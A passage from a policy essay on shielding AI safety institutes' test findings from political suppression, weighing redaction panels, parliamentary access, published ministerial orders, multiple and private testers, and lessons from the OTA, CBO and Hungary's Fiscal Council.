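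A better rule would let someone with no stake in the result, such as a judge or a small panel with security clearance, decide what to redact. The institute would propose its own redactions, and a minister or developer who wanted more would have to persuade the panel within a few weeks. The published report would show how many passages the panel had removed and whether each was dangerous or only commercially sensitive. The panel would still depend on intelligence agencies and developers for advice about what is dangerous, so it might defer to them too often.

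### Reports to the legislature

Legislators could be given findings that are withheld from the public. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Pip White, the company's head in Britain and Ireland, refused on December 4. In her letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), she accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that a good reason to withhold material from the public does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

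Byrne's distinction is sound, but he has little power to enforce it against an American company. A statute could require a public institute to send its complete reports to a named committee and to ministers at the same time, so that ministers could not suppress a finding without the committee noticing.

The details of such a rule matter. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of members of both Houses who read secret material, sent the prime minister its report on Russian interference in October 2019. By law he had to clear it before publication. He cleared it only after the general election that December, and it did not come out until July 2020 because the new Parliament took months to appoint a new committee. The law let the prime minister remove secrets and required the committee to say if he had, but it set no deadline, so he could also choose the timing.

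### Published orders

A minister may sometimes have a good reason to stop a report. New Zealand requires ministers to publish their directions to its superannuation fund, and a similar rule could let a minister stop a report openly. The institute's director could refuse to withhold a finding without a written order, publish the order on the day it arrived, and release the finding after 60 days unless the minister signed another order.

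British civil servants already have something similar. If the top official in a department thinks a spending plan is poor value, she can ask the minister for a written direction to go ahead, which the government normally publishes. The head of the Home Office did this in April 2022 over the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. The home secretary ordered him to proceed, and the government published his request and her direction within days.

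The direction didn't stop the Rwanda plan, and a published order wouldn't stop a determined minister either. But it would let outsiders trace the decision to a person, which they couldn't do with confidence for the American halt. The director must be willing to ask for the order, so it works best if the director has some protection from dismissal.

### Several governments as testers

A finding is harder to suppress if more than one body has it. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that two institutes in different countries each catch 80% of flaws, independently of each other, and publish everything. If neither reports a flaw in a model, the chance that it has one is only 1%. If each government suppresses half of its institute's findings, again independently, that chance rises to 8.3%, which is worse than with a single institute that publishes everything. Real testers use similar methods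 and miss some of the same flaws, so the benefit of a second institute would be smaller than in this example.

Governments may not act independently either. On September 9, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. Fifteen days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked for American review to come first. The interruption has since ended. In a written answer on December 3, *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a Foreign Office minister stated that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment.

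As long as a few American companies control the leading models, the White House could put the same pressure on every foreign institute at once. Testing by several countries is most dependable for open-weight models, which nobody can withhold. The EU is better able than other foreign governments to test closed models because its AI Office can legally demand access.

### Private verifiers

Private testers are harder for a government to silence, but they may depend on the companies they test. Under the draft Great American AI Act, for example, each large developer would choose its own auditor from licensed firms.

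Who chooses the auditor matters even when every auditor is honest. Suppose three licensed firms catch 90%, 80% and 40% of serious flaws. If developers all pick the firm that catches the fewest, it will catch 8 of the 20 flaws in the earlier example, and a clean audit will leave a 13% risk of a serious flaw. That is the same risk as when officials suppress half of a good institute's findings. If someone assigns the firms at random, they will catch 14 flaws on average, and the risk will be 7%.

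The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes taking the choice of auditor away from developers. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. The proposal draws on US rules for auditing company accounts, under which an independent board overseen by the government supervises the auditors. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, reason that rulings such as *Slaughter* have made federal agencies less independent, so the government should oversee private testers rather than rely on its own testers.

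The proposal goes too far in saying that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves and by firms they choose, because the British and American institutes also test models. It does solve auditor shopping, but it has two weaknesses. Developers with the most to hide are the least likely to opt in. And a president who can dismiss the head of an agency could probably dismiss the head of a federal clearinghouse, whose replacement could then change the accreditation standards or the way auditors are assigned. This would take longer and involve more people than ordering one office to stop publishing, so the proposal offers some protection from political interference.

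The closest existing example of a private system comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start a month before they have standards to audit against. This is close to what Cotra warned about in September.

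Some American states go further. Illinois passed the first state law requiring independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits are annual and begin in 2028. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A president cannot order a state to stop enforcing its own law, though Congress could override it. A developer may release several models between annual audits, so the audits are better suited to checking a company's security and procedures than the abilities of a particular model.

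Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's institute help set requirements for private firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which already certifies laboratories, would decide which firms met them. Losing access to new models again would then weaken the institute less, because part of its influence would come from standards. But it would need a wider mandate, and its technical staff would have less time for testing.

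### Conflicts of interest, leaks and lost access

No tester is free of conflicts of interest. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But METR cannot do this kind of work without what Anthropic calls "employee-like access". METR did contradict Anthropic about the warning threshold, which is encouraging, but it also reached a reassuring conclusion about the overall risk. We don't know how the relationship would hold up if METR found that a model was too dangerous to release. A public institute has a different conflict, because its ministers may want to promote the industry. It is probably safer to use several testers with different conflicts than to look for one that has none.

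More testers also mean more places where secrets can leak. METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own, both of which it called near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models. In May, they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. If each of five testers had a 5% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be 23%.

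Evaluators can reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises and taking no data away, which is one attraction of Burnham's idea of placing experts inside the companies. But this also makes them more dependent on the developer. They would need a right to share their conclusions outside the company, even when the evidence had to stay there.

Wherever access is voluntary, there is a real risk that publishing findings will make developers less willing to grant access or speak candidly to the tester, and this is the most natural objection for them to raise. The September interruption in Britain is poor evidence for it, because the known pressure came from the White House and was unrelated to what the institute published.

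On the earlier numbers, publishing everything would leave the public worse off only if the developers of more than roughly half the models withdrew from testing. If the institute tests half the models and publishes everything it finds, the public learns of 8 flaws, the same number as when the institute tests every model and officials suppress half of the findings. But the government would know of 8 flaws instead of 16, so a minister who cares mainly about private warnings has a reason to prefer secrecy.

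The law can protect candour without hiding findings. American courts cannot admit the transport safety board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so an airline can cooperate without the report being used against it in those cases. The regulator can still act on what the board finds. H.R. 9363 goes much further, because it would ban the use of information a company has shared to regulate that company. The decider could then not act on much of what the tester had learned.

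The Commons committee lists compulsory access among the powers Britain lacks. It would stop developers from withdrawing from testing, but it would not make their engineers volunteer where they think a model is weakest. Hearing this from engineers is often the quickest way for a tester to find a flaw.

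## Where does the comparison with funds and central banks fail?

A central bank sets interest rates for a whole country, and a sovereign wealth fund invests the public's savings. An AI safety institute tests models and writes reports, and outside the EU it cannot make anyone act on them. An institute's independence is therefore easier to justify than a central bank's, but harder to keep. Central banks have a published measure of their performance, their own income and a public that notices when prices rise, and an institute has none of these. It more closely resembles the bodies that check budgets or advise legislatures, several of which politicians have closed or severely weakened.

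### No inflation rate for AI testing

The British government can use a monthly inflation figure from a separate statistics office to check whether the Bank of England has met its 2% target. There is no such figure for judging AI testers. If one institute reports that a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks and another reports 40%, both may have done competent work, because the result depends on the tools, time and prompts they gave the model.

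A law can order an institute to measure accurately, but outsiders can't easily check whether it has, which weakens both the mandate and the institute's protection against removal. A minister can call an unwelcome result bad work, and an institute that does bad work can call the criticism interference. If the law allowed dismissal only for neglect or inefficiency, the two sides would disagree about whether either had occurred.

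An outside panel could score an institute by giving it models with planted flaws, but the score would be rough. An institute that found 16 of 20 planted flaws could have a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than the ones that arise in training.

Bodies that forecast government budgets have a similar problem. Kopits (2011), in *Independent Fiscal Institutions*, writes that their forecasts are not necessarily better than anyone else's, but that they publish all their data and methods. AI safety institutes can do the same only with data and methods that don't have to stay secret.

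### Money, models and attention

If a government severely underfunded Norway's fund managers, it would soon lose investment returns worth far more than it had saved. Severely underfunding an AI safety institute saves money at once, and the government loses only information, some of which it may not want. Secure funding also protects an institute less than it protects a central bank, because the institute needs developers to hand over their models.

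Investors can punish a reckless government within hours by selling its bonds, but no price moves when an AI safety institute's test report fails to appear. This weakens any protection that relies on publicity, unless someone, such as a legislative committee, is responsible for noticing.

### Pace and secrecy

An AI safety institute's mandate can go out of date faster than a central bank's. Inflation means much the same as it did in 1990, so a central bank mandate written then can still work, but a test written for the chatbots of 2023 covers little of what an agent can do with a computer and a week to work. A government could therefore let an institute's mandate become irrelevant by not updating it. Long terms have a similar drawback, because a director appointed in 2026 for 14 years, the term of a Federal Reserve governor, would serve until 2040, when her technical knowledge might be badly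 out of date.

Secrecy weakens disclosure rules, but central banks also face this problem when they supervise banks. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* points out that the information used to keep the American financial system sound is often confidential to individual firms, and that the law sets no numerical goal for this work. Outsiders therefore find it harder to judge than monetary policy. AI testing has both problems, so bank supervision is a better comparison for it than setting interest rates. The article still describes the case for independence as compelling for both monetary policy and bank supervision.

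### Tucker's democratic objection

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, takes the democratic objection to unelected bodies seriously in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). Voters can remove politicians who fail, but "we cannot vote out our unelected governors", he writes in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* in The Regulatory Review. Courts can stop officials from breaking the law, but they can't make them accountable to voters. Tucker also doesn't think expertise alone justifies independence, since experts can advise ministers and leave the decision to them.

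That is a problem for supporters of AI safety institutes, who often appeal to the institutes' expertise. Few ministers could interpret a raw evaluation of a model's hacking skills. Few could design a bridge either, but that isn't a reason to let engineers decide where bridges are built.

The objection is most serious for a body that could block a model. Its officials would be deciding how much danger the public should accept in return for new medicines, cheaper services or a lead over a rival country. People disagree about this for reasons no test can settle. If the officials were too strict or too lax, voters would have nobody to punish, and stronger legal protection for the officials would make this problem worse.

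Tucker's answer is to limit independent agencies to suitable tasks. He says a legislature should delegate a task only after wide public debate, and only if the task meets seven conditions, which Money and Banking reprints. He wrote the conditions for agencies that exercise public power. An institute that only publishes has little of that power, but the conditions still help to show where ministers should not interfere. The table applies them to AI as it stands in late 2026, but the verdicts are not Tucker's.

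| Tucker's condition | Testing and publishing | Advising what to do | Blocking a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal can be specified | Mostly: measure listed dangers accurately | Partly: advice needs a view of how much risk is too much | No: there is no agreed level of acceptable risk |
| Society's preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Probably: few people want inaccurate results | Not yet | Not yet |
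| Governments have trouble committing themselves | Yes: ministers may want to hide bad results | Yes: ministers may want agreeable advice | Yes: ministers may favour a national company |
| The tools should work, and outside experts exist | Partly: tests find real flaws, but the methods are young | Partly: advice is only as good as the tests | Doubtful, especially for open-weight models |
| No big choices about values, or about who gains and loses | Mostly met | Often not met | Not met |
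| The legislature can oversee the body | Yes, if a committee sees the full reports | Yes, on the same terms | Harder, with urgent decisions and secret evidence |
| Public esteem can hold officials to the goal | Plausible: testers want a name for accuracy | Less certain | Less certain, as people would admire opposite decisions |

The comparison fits testing best, and testing's main weakness is technical. Choosing what to test is still a political decision, like setting a central bank's goals.

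An institute's advice can meet the conditions when politicians have already set the threshold. Suppose a parliament has decided that hospitals may not use a model that leaks patient records more than once in a million requests. An institute that recommends withdrawing a model for exceeding that limit is applying parliament's decision. If it recommended pausing a whole line of research, it would be making a choice that parliament hasn't made.

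The power to block a model fails at least two of Tucker's seven conditions for delegation, those on goals and values. It meets the condition on commitment, which is the best argument for taking the decision away from ministers, but Tucker requires all seven. In his lecture slides *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2023) calls it "sensible" to keep a task under political control if the task cannot satisfy his principles. If it could satisfy them, keeping it under political control loses a chance to make the public better off. By that standard, ministers should keep the power to block models for now and give up control over test results. A legislature could later delegate narrow blocking decisions, once it has agreed on a threshold and put it into law.

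This doesn't mean that no public authority should have the power to block a model. If none does, the company that built the model decides whether to release it, and voters can't remove the company's directors either.

Tucker also says an agency should have several tasks only if they are closely connected and each one meets the conditions. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of the book, warns that giving an agency conflicting goals only moves the political choice elsewhere. The American institute has the kind of mixed mandate that both caution against, since it must measure models accurately while also defending US interests against foreign regulation.

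Politicians may keep a power to override the agency, but the law must define it explicitly, and the legislature and the public must be able to see each use. Tucker would not let politicians suspend the agency's independence informally, even in an emergency. CAISI was not an independent agency, but if it had been, the halt on its model reviews in June 2026 would have broken these rules.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

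From 1972 the US Congress had its own office for studying technology, the Office of Technology Assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* credits it with about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Its board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, chose the director for a term of up to six years. The office laid out the options on a subject without recommending a policy.

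In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress never repealed the office's statute, so American law still provides for a director, a board and an advisory council, though none of them exists. The office's last full appropriation was $21.3 million, about $14 of every $1 million the federal government spent that year. The Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) calls the saving "largely symbolic".

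Critics mainly argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the bill in the House, praised the office's work but said other congressional agencies could do it. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written as the closure approached, noted that the critics' concerns were strikingly similar to those raised before the office opened.

Critics also complained that reports could take 18 months or more and often arrived after Congress had decided. Some Republicans thought the office was biased, above all because of its doubts about Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office of setting out to discredit the plan, but praised its quality controls. Three outside reviewers backed the office's study, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile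 defence. The even split on the board had not persuaded opponents that the office was neutral.

Congress later tried to restore some of the expertise it had lost with the Office of Technology Assessment. It began paying the Government Accountability Office for technology assessments in 2002, and in 2019 that agency planned to expand its science team from 49 analysts to 140. The House voted that same year to spend $6 million on reviving the old office, but the final law left the money out.

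### The Congressional Budget Office

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which opened in 1975, estimates what bills would cost. It faced the same new majority in 1995 and survived. Its director serves a four-year term, but either house can dismiss the director by resolution, so the position has weak legal protection.

Politicians have often tried to use that weakness. Reagan pressed Republicans in Congress to remove the CBO's first director, Alice Rivlin, but their leaders refused, according to Moynihan in *Congress Fights Back...Against Congress*. The present director, Phillip Swagel, worked in George W. Bush's administration and was a bipartisan choice in 2019. Washington Monthly (2025) reported that some Democratic Senate staff wanted him dismissed in 2021. Econbrowser's *"First thing we do, let's kill all the beancounters" Part 3* recounts that Trump called the CBO "very hostile" in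 2025 after it estimated that his tax and spending bill would add $2.4 trillion to deficits. In January 2026 a House member introduced H. Res. 1006 to remove Swagel, according to govinfo's *Congressional Budget Office*.

Swagel was still in office in July, when a large group of House Republicans arranged to meet him as they worked out how to pay for another bill, according to Political Wire's *House Republicans to Huddle with CBO Chief* (2026). Congress had also raised the CBO's funding from $70.0 million to $74.8 million in a year when leading Republicans were attacking it, judging by the figures in Swagel's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Request for Appropriations* for 2026 and his testimony for 2027.

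This is probably because Congress needs the estimates. The law requires one for nearly every bill a committee approves, and the Senate's special procedure for passing budget bills by a simple majority depends on them. Politicians can still get around them. In 2025 Senate Republicans let the chairman of their budget committee choose the baseline, so that extending expiring tax cuts counted as free. The CBO still published its ordinary estimate of about $3.3 trillion in extra deficits, and the Senate passed the bill.

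### Hungary's Fiscal Council

On paper, Hungary's Fiscal Council was better protected than either American office. A 2008 law gave its three members non-renewable nine-year terms, which spanned two elections. The president, the central bank governor and the head of the State Audit Office nominated one each, and parliament elected them unanimously. The Council had its own staff and a right to government data within two weeks. It formally depended on politicians only for its yearly budget.

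Hungary's Fiscal Council lasted nearly two years. Kopits, who chaired it, says it criticised a Socialist government and then, from May 2010, a government of Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, which held two-thirds of the seats in parliament. That autumn the Council called the medium-term forecasts behind the new budget grossly optimistic. A Fidesz member proposed cutting its funding to almost nothing, and the government then eliminated its staff and replaced its members. The new Council had an unpaid, part-time chair and two ex officio members, the heads of the central bank and the audit office. Kopits lost his post and is hardly neutral, but *Uncertain times in Hungary* (2012), on the outside economist's blog Mainly Macro, also says the government effectively abolished the Council.

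Hungary's borrowing costs rose again that year relative to those of safer countries, while Britain's fell after it created a similar office. Kopits thinks investors were judging the two governments. But Hungary was also taking over private pension funds and imposing special taxes on some industries, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from its treatment of the Council. Investors did notice, but the government went ahead.

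Orbán's government also wanted to oust the central bank governor in 2010, but failed after the European Central Bank objected that his removal would breach an EU treaty. In the same months, the same majority was able to destroy the body that only national law protected. AI safety institutes, like that body, have no treaty protecting them.

A new constitution later gave the Council a veto over any budget that broke a limit on public debt. László Domokos argued in an article on Hungarian public finance that the Council had received a stronger mandate. Its formal powers were stronger, but it lacked the staff to analyse the budgets it could now block. The Orange Files' *The Budget Council* reports that the EU objected to the veto because it restricted an elected legislature and could let the president dissolve parliament. The reform had replaced budget analysis, the task that best fits Tucker's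 conditions, with a veto, which fits them worst.

After Fidesz lost power in 2026, parliament abolished the Fiscal Council's veto in a constitutional amendment adopted on July 13 (CMS, *Hungary’s parliament passes amendment of the constitution*, 2026). The Council would only give opinions, but a government bill proposed giving it a separate budget line under parliament (Tóbiás, *Újabb ütést vitt be a Tisza*, 2026). In October, the Council agreed unanimously that it had no fundamental objection to the new government's first budget (Székely, *Nem talált kivetnivalót a Magyar-kormány első költségvetésében a Költségvetési Tanács*, 2026). Its chairman, Gábor Horváth, had started a six-year term in January 2024 (Fiscal Council of Hungary), so at least one fixed term survived the change of government.

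### How often do agencies end?

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 251 of 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the end of 1997, contrary to the common assumption that government agencies last forever. The article gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

In any given year, an agency was about 67% more likely to end if the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when the parties shared power. A change of party in the House had no clear effect by itself.

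Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive decision. On these estimates, a statute more than offsets the added risk from an unfriendly president. If an agency without a statute faced a 3% yearly risk of ending under a friendly president, it would face 5% under an unfriendly one. With a statute, its risk under the unfriendly president would be about 2.5%. Part of the difference between agencies with and without statutes may reflect political support, because an agency that can get a law through Congress already has supporters there. A separate budget line made no clear difference.

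These findings fit AI safety institutes only loosely. Lewis left out advisory and research bodies, though he included the Office of Technology Assessment, and he didn't count an agency as ended if it had only changed its name. His data would therefore not include the American institute's name changes or its publication halt, and a similar rule would count Hungary's Council as having survived 2010. The United States will have divided government from January 2027, and agencies have been less likely to be abolished under divided government. That offers the institute's staff some reassurance, but its reports were stopped without abolishing it.

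### What separated survivors from casualties?

Legal protection does not explain which of these institutions survived. The Office of Technology Assessment had a statute and Hungary's Council had nine-year terms, while the CBO's director can be removed by a single vote. Age and a change of party don't explain it either, since both American offices were about two decades old when the Republicans took Congress in 1995.

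A body is better protected when the government needs its work. Congress could carry on without technology assessments, but it would have had to rewrite its budget procedures to do without cost estimates. A body is also easier to close if its opponents can name a substitute. AI safety institutes are vulnerable to this because a government can send secret tests to an intelligence agency and leave the rest to private auditors.

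The number of people who had to agree also mattered. Reagan needed the agreement of congressional leaders to remove Rivlin, whereas Orbán's party could change any Hungarian law alone. Venezuela's budget office, modeled largely on the American one, lasted three years before President Hugo Chávez closed it in 2000.

A good reputation with both parties probably helps, but it takes time to earn. According to Kopits, the CBO earned a reputation for impartiality only after it had been as critical of a Democratic administration as of a Republican one. He thinks a new body needs to pass that test over at least two electoral cycles. Hungary's Council criticised governments of both sides, but it didn't last long enough to benefit.

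A handful of cases can't show how much each factor matters, and the CBO could have survived for other reasons, such as its larger budget. Still, demand is the factor a legislature could most easily create for an AI safety institute. It could forbid government departments to buy an advanced model until the institute had published a report on it. A minister who silenced the institute would then delay his own department's purchases, and developers who wanted government contracts would have a reason to offer their models for testing. The rule would also put pressure on the institute to work fast and approve what ministers wanted to buy, so the rule should require only a published report, not a favourable one.
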